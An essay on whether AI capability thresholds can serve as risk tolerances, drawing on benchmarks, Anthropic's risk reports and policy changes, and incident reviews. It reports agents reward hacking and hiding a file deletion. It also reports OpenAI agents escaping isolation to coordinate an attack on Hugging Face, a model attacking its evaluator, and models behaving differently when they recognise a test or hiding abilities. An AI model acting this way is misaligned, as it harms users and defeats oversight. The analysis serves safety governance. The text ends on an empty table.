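Two equally capable agents fall on the same side of a capability threshold, even if one causes harm far more often than the other. Suppose each carries out 10,000 tasks a year in which it could do irreversible damage. An agent that does such damage once in a million tasks would cause, on average, one incident every 100 years, while one that does it once in a thousand tasks would cause ten a year.

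Propensities differ widely. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, with a benchmark for reward hacking, or cheating to complete a task. Gray Swan gives agents ordinary work in 25 scenarios and averages the share of runs in which each agent cheats. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

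Gray Swan has tested 20 models this way. The table shows nine of them.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
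| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest. The benchmark is fairly small, with 11 environments and five repeats of each variant, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance. Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which is far too narrow to explain the difference between the top and bottom of the table.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how closely the scenarios resemble real work. The company pays for its public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

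Cheating rates also depend heavily on the tasks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a METR finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one set of programming tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% rate on Gray Swan's scenarios is therefore not the chance that it will cheat in a real office, and cheating on office work is far less serious than causing a catastrophe.

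The models in the tracker differ in both capability and propensity, so the tracker alone doesn't show that the two are independent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, examined the relationship more directly in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. An automated monitor reviewed how models behaved in hacking tests where the rules put some targets and methods off limits. Every model sometimes tried to cheat, and the rate showed no clear trend as capability increased. AISI concludes that how a developer trains a model substantially affects how often it cheats. The monitor may have missed some attempts, so the true rates could be higher.

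Newer models can behave better or worse than older ones. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than Claude Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorized attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. AISI simulated all the targets and switched off the filters that would normally block such attacks, so the result describes the model's own tendencies, not the product customers use.

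AISI also points out that a constant rate of cheating could do more harm as models improve, because a more capable model may find methods that are more damaging and harder to detect. A capability threshold covers this effect on how bad an incident can be, but not the model's propensity to cheat, which affects how often incidents happen.

A developer could still use a capability threshold to decide when propensity starts to matter, and then treat evidence of good behavior as one of the required safeguards. This is a sensible approach, close to what Anthropic recommends for misaligned systems. But the developer would have to decide how rare the bad behavior must be, which is a question about risk tolerance. It would also need stronger evidence than a clean test record. In a September change to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that an absence of observed failures does not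 establish that a model is reliable across settings.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. For the test, it had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking requests, according to *Your AIs don't do what you want*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

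METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the automated scoring worked. Some recognized in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task but still took part.

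The attack required considerable hacking ability, so a weak model with the same tendency to cheat could not have carried it out. To that extent, the incident supports capability thresholds. But ability was only one of several conditions for the harm. The same models would probably have done no harm to Hugging Face if the isolation had worked, or if they had stopped at the limits of their task.

In an earlier test, AISI misconfigured a hacking task so that it was impossible to solve, and the model being tested ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI writes that it could have succeeded if the systems had been less secure. The comparison is loose because the two cases involved different test setups and numbers of agents, but in both, an impossible task led to similar conduct and the outcome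 depended partly on containment.

The break-in also raises a problem for thresholds when a system tests below them. METR found that the agents reached milestones together that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. A developer that tests agents one at a time could correctly find that each falls short of a threshold, then deploy a thousand that together exceed it.

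The dangerous activity in the incident was a capability evaluation. It took place inside the company, before any decision about releasing the more capable of the two models involved, so a threshold that restricts only public release would not have applied.

METR's account has limits. Three researchers worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. Their data also left out a small fraction of the relevant activity. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except in the places it marks.

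### Several risks at once

A developer with thresholds in several domains faces two further problems, even if each threshold tracks the risk in its own domain well.

Capability thresholds set separately may correspond to different levels of risk, which, as Koessler and colleagues point out, leads a company to spend its safety budget inconsistently. Suppose a model just below the biological threshold carries a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, and a model just below the cyber threshold carries a risk of 1 in 1,000 of equally severe harm. A safeguard that halves the risk would prevent 100 times as much expected harm in the cyber domain as in the biological one. But if a model has crossed only the biological threshold, the company would spend the money on biology under its policy.

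Different levels of risk can be justified. A biological attack might kill far more people than a cyberattack, and regulators in other industries demand lower likelihoods for larger disasters. A company could defend a difference on these grounds if it had chosen it deliberately, but it can't know whether a difference exists until it estimates the risks. Koessler and colleagues accept that risk estimates could fix the inconsistency without a formal limit on risk.

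Capability thresholds also don't account for how risks accumulate. A model might fall just short of every threshold and still pose an unacceptable total risk. Developers can add up risk estimates from different domains, but they can't add "almost significant help with biology" to "almost significant help with hacking", because capabilities have no common unit.

Abilities can also combine within a single attack. Suppose an attacker must first trick an employee and then break into a network, with a 10% chance of success at each step. The overall chance of success is 1%. If a model raises the chance at each step to 30%, the overall chance rises to 9%. Each threefold increase might fall below the separate threshold for persuasion or hacking, even though the attack is now nine times as likely to succeed.

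The EU AI Act explicitly addresses the accumulation of risk for systems it classes as high-risk, such as some hiring systems. Koessler and colleagues note that both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must be acceptable. Anthropic has adopted a similar structure for its risk reports, which must assess each threat separately and then the overall risk. This addresses the problem well, but it is part of the risk report and not the thresholds.

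### Thresholds that include use

Developers could also respond to these objections by basing thresholds on more than capability. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies committed to set thresholds for intolerable risk. They agreed that a threshold could refer to model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, "deployment contexts and/or other relevant risk factors".

Anthropic has begun to include usage in its thresholds. The first column of its threshold table is now headed "Capability or usage threshold", although the introductory text still calls the entries capability thresholds. The two entries for weapons describe abilities, while the entry for misaligned systems covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", together with a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. A company could cross this threshold by giving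 an existing model more permissions, without training a new one.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends partly on how fast AI is progressing. A company can reach it with models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It can also reach it if AI progress reaches twice the rate expected without large contributions from AI, and automation is a plausible cause. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the second condition would not be met if AI tools were making progress much faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace was steady or slowing. Two equally capable models could therefore fall on different sides of the threshold, depending on what else was speeding up or slowing down research at the time.

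The entry for misaligned systems is therefore only partly a capability threshold, and the second condition for automated research is not one at all. Both are closer to what a safety engineer would call risk indicators. The developer has to monitor how people use the model after release as well as test it beforehand, because a later change in use can cross the threshold.

For internal use, this is a clear improvement. A company can look up which systems its models have access to, and that access is a good indication of how much damage they could do. The wording is still loose, since "highly relied on" and "extensive" are no more exact than "significant", but a company could replace these terms with a list of specific permissions. Widening the threshold for biological weapons in the same way would be much harder, because the company would need to know how many people want to build such weapons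 and how well governments could contain an outbreak. Each such factor would make the threshold follow risk more closely but also make the threshold harder to measure, and a threshold that included all of them would be an estimate of risk.

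## Whether capabilities can be measured more reliably than risk

Anyone with access to a model can give it a task and see whether it succeeds, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate their frequency. A capability threshold that tracks risk only roughly could still be the better tool if developers can apply it much more reliably than a limit on risk.

### The practical case

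The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the industry's version of this argument. Aviation regulators can limit the chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour because they have data on past flights and understand how aircraft fail. Frontier AI has no such history, may fail in ways nobody has seen, and has effects on society that are hard to model. The Forum therefore calls capability thresholds an "effective compromise" between risk thresholds and compute thresholds. It accepts that capabilities are an "indirect proxy for risk" and expects risk thresholds to offer a more direct basis for decisions if robust ways to estimate risk are developed. The paper leaves open how a developer should determine that a model has crossed a threshold.

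The first draft of NIST AI 800-1, a guide to managing the misuse of powerful general-purpose models, based deployment decisions on risk. Under the draft, which NIST published in July 2024, a developer would decide what level of misuse risk was unacceptable, estimate the risk from each model, and deploy the model only if the risk was within its tolerance. This approach applied the logic of Map 1.5 and Measure 2.6 to frontier models.

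Schuett, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) objected to that last step. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, they argued that risk estimates are still too unreliable for developers to base deployment decisions on whether an estimate exceeds a risk threshold. They wanted NIST to tell developers to deploy a model only if it lacks the capabilities of concern or has adequate safeguards. They would use risk thresholds mainly to help set the capability thresholds, as Koessler and colleagues also recommend (the two groups share authors). They also pointed out that the draft gave no guidance on how to estimate risk and seemed to use "risk threshold" and "risk tolerance" interchangeably.

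NIST published a second draft of the guide in January 2025 but does not appear to have issued a final version. The guide could have become the clearest official US advice for frontier developers to compare estimated risk with a stated tolerance.

In the same comments, Schuett and colleagues wrote that the science of evaluating models, like that of estimating risk, "is still in its infancy". A model may do well on a test of weapons knowledge because it has memorized the answers, and reordering the answer options can substantially change scores on popular benchmarks. A model may also have a real ability that users fail to draw out or benefit from. Schuett and colleagues claim only that capability tests are more reliable than risk estimates, which could be true even if neither is reliable enough for the decision at hand.

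### Why absence is harder to show than presence

A single success proves that a model can do something, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the model might have succeeded with a better prompt, better tools or another attempt. Yet developers mostly need evidence that a model can't do something, so that they can release it without stronger safeguards.

For statistical reasons alone, testers need many trials to show that a model rarely succeeds at a task. If a model fails 30 times in a row, its true success rate could still be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that upper bound to 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 failures in a row, and some of the relevant tasks take an AI agent hours. Even low success rates matter because attackers can keep trying. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, someone who makes 200 independent attempts has an 87% chance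 of succeeding at least once.

This calculation assumes that the tester uses the model as skillfully as an attacker would. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as taking the best of several attempts or having the model reason step by step. The company thought it probably had not underestimated its models by much. It also admitted that it could not use its methods to predict confidently how far a model was from a threshold, although its first policy had called for a safety margin.

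Developers often avoid these difficulties by testing models on an easier task that the dangerous ability would require. A model that cannot answer basic questions about laboratory methods, for example, is unlikely to guide a novice through months of laboratory work. Such a test is inexpensive, and it is convincing as long as models fail it. A pass does not prove that a model is dangerous, but it removes the developer's evidence that the model is safe, so the developer has to find a harder test.

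### Claude Opus 4.6 and the survey of 16 people

Anthropic reached that point with its threshold for automated AI research, which then meant a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but added that confidently ruling this out was "increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

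According to the February risk report, Opus 4.6 had reached or nearly reached the maximum score on most tasks in one internal set of research tests. On a second set it scored 0.613, just above the threshold of 0.6. Anthropic would have ruled out equivalence to an entry-level researcher if the score had been below that threshold, which the person who designed the tests had chosen by judgment.

Anthropic then relied mainly on a survey in which it asked 16 technical staff whether three months of improvements to the surrounding software could enable the model to replace an entry-level researcher. It reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

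METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found serious problems with this evidence. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%, so sixteen such answers could mean almost no chance or a 45% chance. Five people had initially chosen a different answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, but one never directly answered the question. METR also thought the survey's wording might have nudged staff to understate the model's abilities.

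METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a field of research. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, which makes METR's criticism more credible than its agreement.

By this stage the capability assessment had become a forecast. Staff were judging the probability that their colleagues could reach a certain result within three months, and critics consider this kind of expert judgment too weak a basis for risk estimates. The survey was also cruder than the ransomware study by Murray and colleagues, in which experts gave numerical estimates.

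Anthropic responded by assessing risk more directly. It had already promised that every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5 would get a sabotage risk report written to the standard required above the threshold. Anthropic said it did this "so as not to rely on difficult and subjective assessments of model capabilities". This reasoning reverses the usual argument that developers should measure capability because risk is too hard to estimate.

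### Acting before the tests settle the question

A developer can also apply a threshold's safeguards before it knows whether a model has crossed the threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models.

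Nine months later, in February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was still highly uncertain and that its models under ASL-3 protections "potentially" met its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. If it had waited for proof, it would have released several increasingly capable models with weaker protection.

This is the best use of an imprecise test. The developer only has to notice when the test no longer clearly rules out a capability, and a false alarm leads to some extra engineering work and some wrongly blocked requests. But false alarms can do much more damage. As of February, Anthropic had not extended its filters to every use that might help someone develop a novel weapon, because doing so could hold back beneficial research in the life sciences. It was unsure whether any way of making the risk very low would be worth the burden on society. When a precaution is that burdensome,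 being unable to rule out the capability is not enough to justify it, and the developer needs some idea of how likely the harm is.

### From test scores to laboratory work

For biological weapons, developers must also work out what a score means for someone in a laboratory. On questions about creative ways to engineer harmless organisms, Opus 4.6 scored 0.603, against 0.14 for people with PhDs, which suggests that the model is far better than human experts. But in another trial, PhD-level experts used the model to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and their protocols contained 5.6 critical failures on average, which suggests that it still leaves expert users with serious mistakes. Anthropic had decided in advance that an average of 1.8 or more would rule out the ability it was testing for.

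A randomized trial is the most direct way to find out whether a model helps. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues recruited 153 novices to work in a real laboratory on tasks that together model part of the work of producing a virus. One group could use mid-2025 AI models and the internet, and the other had only the internet. The main measure was how many people completed a core set of tasks.

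The AI models made no significant difference to this measure. About 5.2% of the group with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it, or roughly four people against five. In the secondary results, the group with AI had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

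The trial is good evidence against inferring uplift directly from test scores, because models that answered difficult biology questions well did not turn many novices into competent laboratory workers. However, the trial tested models that are now more than a year old, and newer ones may give better practical help, for example by correcting mistakes as a user makes them.

But the trial cannot show that the uplift was small enough to be safe. A rough calculation from the completion rates gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups, from about 9 percentage points lower with AI to about 6 points higher. In the worked example of a biological attack, the highest tolerable uplift was 1 percentage point with safeguards that stopped 99% of attempts, and 0.01 percentage points with no safeguards. At the completion rates seen in this trial, a study would need about 9,000 people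 in each group to detect a rise of 1 point reliably, and nearly 90 million to detect a rise of 0.01 points.

Completing laboratory tasks also differs from carrying out an attack, so these figures illustrate the scale of the problem and are not a plan for a study. Still, they show that a developer cannot use trials alone to establish that risk is within a very low tolerance. It would have to rely on quantitative risk modeling and accept most of the uncertainty that involves.

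### Models that recognize tests

All these methods assume that a model performs as well in a test as it would for a user. Anthropic warns in its current policy that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing".

An experiment at Anthropic shows that recognizing a test can change a model's behavior. Researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue high scores by any means, then gave it programming tasks that it could not solve honestly. The model cheated often, but it cheated significantly less when the researchers described the same setup as a test for cheating, and it often reasoned that the test rewarded honesty. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes the experiment in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), his review of the company's August risk report.

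The experiment concerned what a model tends to do, but a model that recognizes a test could also hide an ability by failing on purpose. A model that completes a dangerous task in a test can certainly do it, whereas a model that fails may be incapable or unwilling. Test awareness therefore weakens only the evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, which is the evidence developers most need.

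Researchers can look for deliberate failure by reading a model's written reasoning, but developers can accidentally make this method less reliable. If training rewards or penalizes the reasoning, a model may learn to write reasoning that looks good. Anthropic found that it had unintentionally exposed the reasoning in about 5.1% of the relevant training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, compared with 0.2% for Opus 4.6. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic believes this made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially harder to monitor.

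These problems also affect most risk assessments, which rely on the same tests, so risk is no easier to measure than capability. A developer therefore needs other evidence, such as how a model behaves in real use and whether its safeguards would hold if it were more capable than it seemed.

### What Anthropic's August 2026 ratings measure

In its risk reports, Anthropic combines such evidence to judge how much risk remains after safeguards. The August 2026 report covers the company's models up to 15 July, including Model 2, an internal model that the company does not plan to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

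The argument behind this rating is structured like a calculation. Anthropic defines the risk as the total catastrophic harm expected from misalignment after safeguards. It divides this into harm from known misalignment, from unknown misalignment that affects a model's behavior broadly, and from unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. For each part, it considers the probability, the expected harm and the share of that harm safeguards would not prevent.

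This resembles the formula in the worked example, but Anthropic fills it in with words. Expected harm from known misalignment is "low", broad unknown misalignment is "very unlikely", and safeguards are "somewhat likely" to mitigate it. There is no rule for multiplying "very unlikely" by "somewhat likely". Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low", but chose "low" because it had become less certain.

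That was a sensible response, and a capability threshold could not have prompted it. The incidents gave Anthropic reason to doubt how well it understood its models, even if they revealed no new ability. The rating for automated research also rose from "very low" to "low", and the company expressed less confidence in that rating than before.

In the section on chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic corrects its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", according to Mowshowitz. It also discloses there that the filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not covered some of its contractors' conversations with its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had used the models without the filters.

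A test of a model's biological knowledge could not have revealed this gap, because the fault was in a safeguard. A risk assessment is supposed to catch such faults, but Anthropic published its February assessment while the filters were still off for that traffic. Assessing the whole risk gives a developer more chances to notice a problem, but the developer can also make mistakes in more parts of the assessment.

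Anthropic also weighs the risks of its work against the benefits. In February, it concluded that its development and deployment passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because they kept the company in a position to do beneficial things. In August, it again concluded that the benefits were sufficient, citing examples such as its restricted release of Mythos Preview to help organizations secure their software, its support for some safety legislation, and the information it publishes about risk. Mowshowitz sees merit in several of the examples but notes that Anthropic cannot be objective about its own value.

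The company does not quantify the overall risks or benefits, so a reader cannot tell how much worse the risks would have to be to change the answer. A rating of "low" could pass this test by a wide or narrow margin.

### Comparing a word with a limit

To compare a verbal rating with a risk tolerance, a reader needs to know what range of likelihoods the word covers. Mowshowitz observes that "very low", "low" and "medium" do not seem to have strict definitions. Anthropic called the same risk both "low" and "very low" within a few pages of its February discussion of automated research.

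Risk can also increase without changing its verbal rating. In a separate report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged the overall risk to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". If "very low" covered everything from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000 a year, the risk could grow a hundredfold and still be rated "very low". Anthropic deserves credit for mentioning the increase, but readers can't tell whether the risk rose by 10% or fiftyfold.

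The August report does include some numbers for novel biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz relays Anthropic's ranges for the three steps that would lead to a catastrophe. The last two rows of the table show the results of multiplying them.

| Step | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One threat actor attempts to develop such a weapon | 1% | 10% |
| The attempt succeeds | 1% | 10% |
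| Someone uses or accidentally releases the weapon within a decade | 5% | 20% |
| All three steps, for one actor | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 500 |
| All three steps, for ten actors | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 50 |

The last row matches the overall range in the report, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. The high end equals 0.2% a year. In February, Anthropic had described this threat as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

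With numbers, a reader can at least attempt a comparison. UK authorities accept a 1 in 1,000,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 1,000 people in the transport of dangerous substances. The high estimate for a novel weapon is 2,000 times that, and the event could kill millions. However, the estimate seems to cover the whole threat, not just the part that Anthropic's models add. If the models raised the threat by 1%, the added risk would be 1 in 50,000 a year on the high estimate, which is 20 times the UK figure, and 1 in 20 million on the low one, which is a twentieth of it.

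The comparison therefore leaves open whether the risk is acceptable, but it shows what the answer depends on, which the word "low" does not. Critics can dispute a particular step, as Mowshowitz does when arguing that states would attempt such a program more often than Anthropic assumes. They can also ask how much the models add.

Verbal ratings would be more useful if developers attached a probability range to each one, for example by defining "low" as a chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year of a stated harm. This would not make the estimates more accurate, but a developer could then commit not to proceed above a certain rating, and outsiders would know roughly what the commitment meant.

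### What remains of the advantage near a threshold

Capability is much easier to measure than risk when a model is far below a threshold. If a model fails simple tasks even with good prompts and tools, developers don't need to estimate how many terrorists exist. Most AI models are probably this far below the threshold for most catastrophic harms, and capability tests let developers set them aside with little effort.

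The advantage shrinks as models improve, although new tests can restore some of it. Anthropic now uses a test called CoBench, which measures the share of problems from the company's own past work that a model can trace to their cause. It excludes problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably. The company thinks a score of 85% would indicate a model that could replace its research staff, and Model 2 scored 62.8%. That leaves more room than the 0.6 line did for Opus 4.6, but the choice of line is again a judgment. Newer models also don't always score higher, since Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and the earlier Mythos Preview scored 54.8%.

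Capability can be measured more reliably than the risk of misuse by outsiders, even near the threshold, though the advantage is smaller there. A risk estimate depends on how much the model helps attackers, so it includes the errors in the capability tests as well as others, such as errors in the estimated number of attackers.

A company may, however, be able to show that the risk from its own AI agents is low without knowing exactly what they can do, because it controls what they can access and can test its monitoring. In the worked example, with one attempt a year and a limit of 1 in 10,000, safeguards that stopped 99.99% of attempts would keep the risk within the limit even if the model guaranteed success. But the developer would have to prove that the safeguards were that effective against a model that might be looking for their weaknesses.

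In both cases, a developer close to a threshold has an estimated probability, either that the model has the capability or that harm will follow, and must still decide how high a probability to accept.

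## Whether crossing a threshold obliges the developer to act

The case for using a capability threshold as a risk tolerance also assumes that a developer behaves differently once a model crosses it. A company that tests carefully, finds its model over the threshold and carries on as before has measured the model's capability without setting a limit. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best example for checking this assumption because the company has issued nine versions since September 2023, with a log of the changes, and disclosed in November 2026 that it had met one of its own thresholds.

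### The commitment to pause, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework of this kind. The original policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place before its models needed them. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, Williams and Freund quote the company's description of the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels".

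As written, this came close to the risk tolerance that the AI RMF asks for, because it applied to absolute risk and exceeding the limit had a consequence. But Anthropic never put a number on "acceptable", so it still decided the limit case by case.

Under version 2, if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic could not implement immediately, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until they were ready. Crossing a threshold therefore did not require Anthropic to stop anything if it considered its temporary measures good enough.

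A footnote allowed Anthropic to depart from its commitments because of competitors' conduct. In the first version, this exception applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Under the much broader second version, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then also invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the risk. Williams and Freund conclude that all of the company's commitments were conditional in principle.

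Still, the old policy changed how Anthropic acted. The company built its ASL-3 protections to meet the policy's requirements and activated them in May 2025, before it was sure a model had crossed the threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0 at Anthropic, has emphasized how much effort those protections took. Anthropic never had to choose between a long pause and using its exception.

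### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the language that implied a pause and separated what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do. Stronger measures, such as security at level 4 on RAND's scale, are now only recommendations, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" on its own.

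Anthropic used to start with demanding safeguards for future models and allow itself to lower them if competitors did not keep up. It now starts with less demanding safeguards and will raise them if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund also find it unclear whether the company would pause if it failed to meet even the commitments it still makes unconditionally.

In explaining the change, Anthropic describes its previous policy as a promise to reduce absolute risk "without regard to" what other developers did. This description omits the exception in the footnote and makes the old policy sound stricter than it was. Williams and Freund make the same complaint about the years before the change, when many people thought the commitment to pause was binding and the company did not correct them.

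Risk Reports, in which Anthropic weighs the remaining absolute risk against the benefits, partly replaced the old limit. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of the policy, normally make the final decision and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Anthropic must follow a stricter procedure when it considers the absolute risk from the industry's AI systems high and justifies proceeding partly by pointing to marginal risk. Its report must then compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the trust must approve the report.

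This approval could be a serious check. The trustees have no financial interest in the company and can generally elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the prospectus for its planned share sale. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the first version of the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Anthropic's experts also draft the report that describes how much marginal risk mattered, its executives approve the report, and the trust does not get a vote if the company describes the role of marginal risk as minor.

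### The argument for dropping the pause

Anthropic's main argument is that catastrophic risk is a collective action problem because it depends on what every frontier developer does. If one company pauses while the others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace of development, and the company that paused can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

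A second argument for weaker obligations is that staff may find it easier to report what they actually think. When crossing a threshold requires very expensive safeguards or a pause, a developer has a reason not to declare that it has crossed one. Anthropic surveyed 16 staff about Claude Opus 4.6 while its old policy was in force, so a different result could have brought the company expensive new obligations.

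Developers have an incentive to deny that a model has crossed a threshold whenever crossing it has consequences. Removing those consequences would make developers more honest, but it would not make their models safer. It would be better to have someone other than the developer declare when a model has crossed a threshold. Under Anthropic's current policy, outside reviewers can publicly disagree with the company's conclusion but cannot overrule it.

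Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 and became more positive as they studied it. They describe three options Anthropic had. It could have kept the commitment and paused when necessary, falling behind its competitors. It could have kept the commitment and used the exception, which would have encouraged it to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could have dropped the commitment and explained why. They prefer the last option, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

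### What the change cost

Williams and Freund still think that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, deploying a model without adequate safeguards would have damaged the company's reputation and perhaps brought in regulators. A pause would also have been a credible warning, because it would have cost Anthropic money. They doubt that people would react as strongly to a Risk Report in which the company called the risk unacceptably high and deployed anyway.

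Some people also trust Anthropic's promises less, since the company withdrew the best-known one before any model tested it. Many other developers modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and they could weaken their own commitments too without adding anything like Risk Reports.

Losing a fixed limit also affects arguments about the size of a risk. Mowshowitz complains in his review of the August 2026 Risk Report that Anthropic concedes versions of his objections at several points without changing its conclusions. If the company had set a limit, a critic who persuaded it that a risk was ten times higher than it had estimated could ask whether the new estimate exceeded that limit. Without one, the company can accept the criticism and still find that the benefits are sufficient.

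The collective action argument supports an exception based on competitors' actions better than it supports having no fixed level of risk. Anthropic could have committed to pause above a stated absolute risk unless a competitor was about to release an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. The company would have been just as honest about competition, and outsiders would know when it was relying on the exception. They cannot easily tell this from a judgment that the benefits outweigh the risks.

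### How total risk can rise while every developer stays within its limit

Marginal risk is a sensible way to decide whether one company's withdrawal would make the world safer, but it has a serious flaw as a limit on risk.

Suppose three companies offer equally capable models with weak safeguards. Each has promised to keep its marginal risk at or below 2 in 10,000 a year. If one company withdrew its model, most attackers would switch to a competitor's, so the chance of an attack would fall only slightly. If all three withdrew, the chance would fall to zero. Each year, all three release more capable models.

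| Chance of an AI-assisted attack, per 10,000 years | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three companies' models are available | 10 | 30 | 90 |
| One company withdraws its model | 9 | 28.5 | 88 |
| Marginal risk of each company | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

By the third year the total risk is nine times as high as in the first, though all three companies have kept their promises. Their marginal risks add up to 6 in 10,000. The other 84 in 10,000 also comes from the models, but it doesn't count against any company's limit because it would remain if that company alone withdrew.

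The example also supports Anthropic's argument. A company that withdrew in the third year would give up its business to reduce the total risk by about 2%. The companies could remove the risk entirely only if they acted together.

However, the calculation assumes that competitors will act the same way whatever the company does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that companies copy one another's safety practices in a "Race to the Top", partly because new recruits tell the employers they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He also accepts that being ahead "accelerates the field". If he is right on both points, a company's restraint may lead others to hold back, and its releases may lead them to speed up. Its marginal risk would then be larger than the table suggests, and an assessment that compares only the models on the market would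 miss the difference.

### Rewording the automated research threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has changed more often than the others. It addresses the concern that AI systems could speed up AI development until dangers appear faster than anyone can prepare for them.

| Version | In effect from | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
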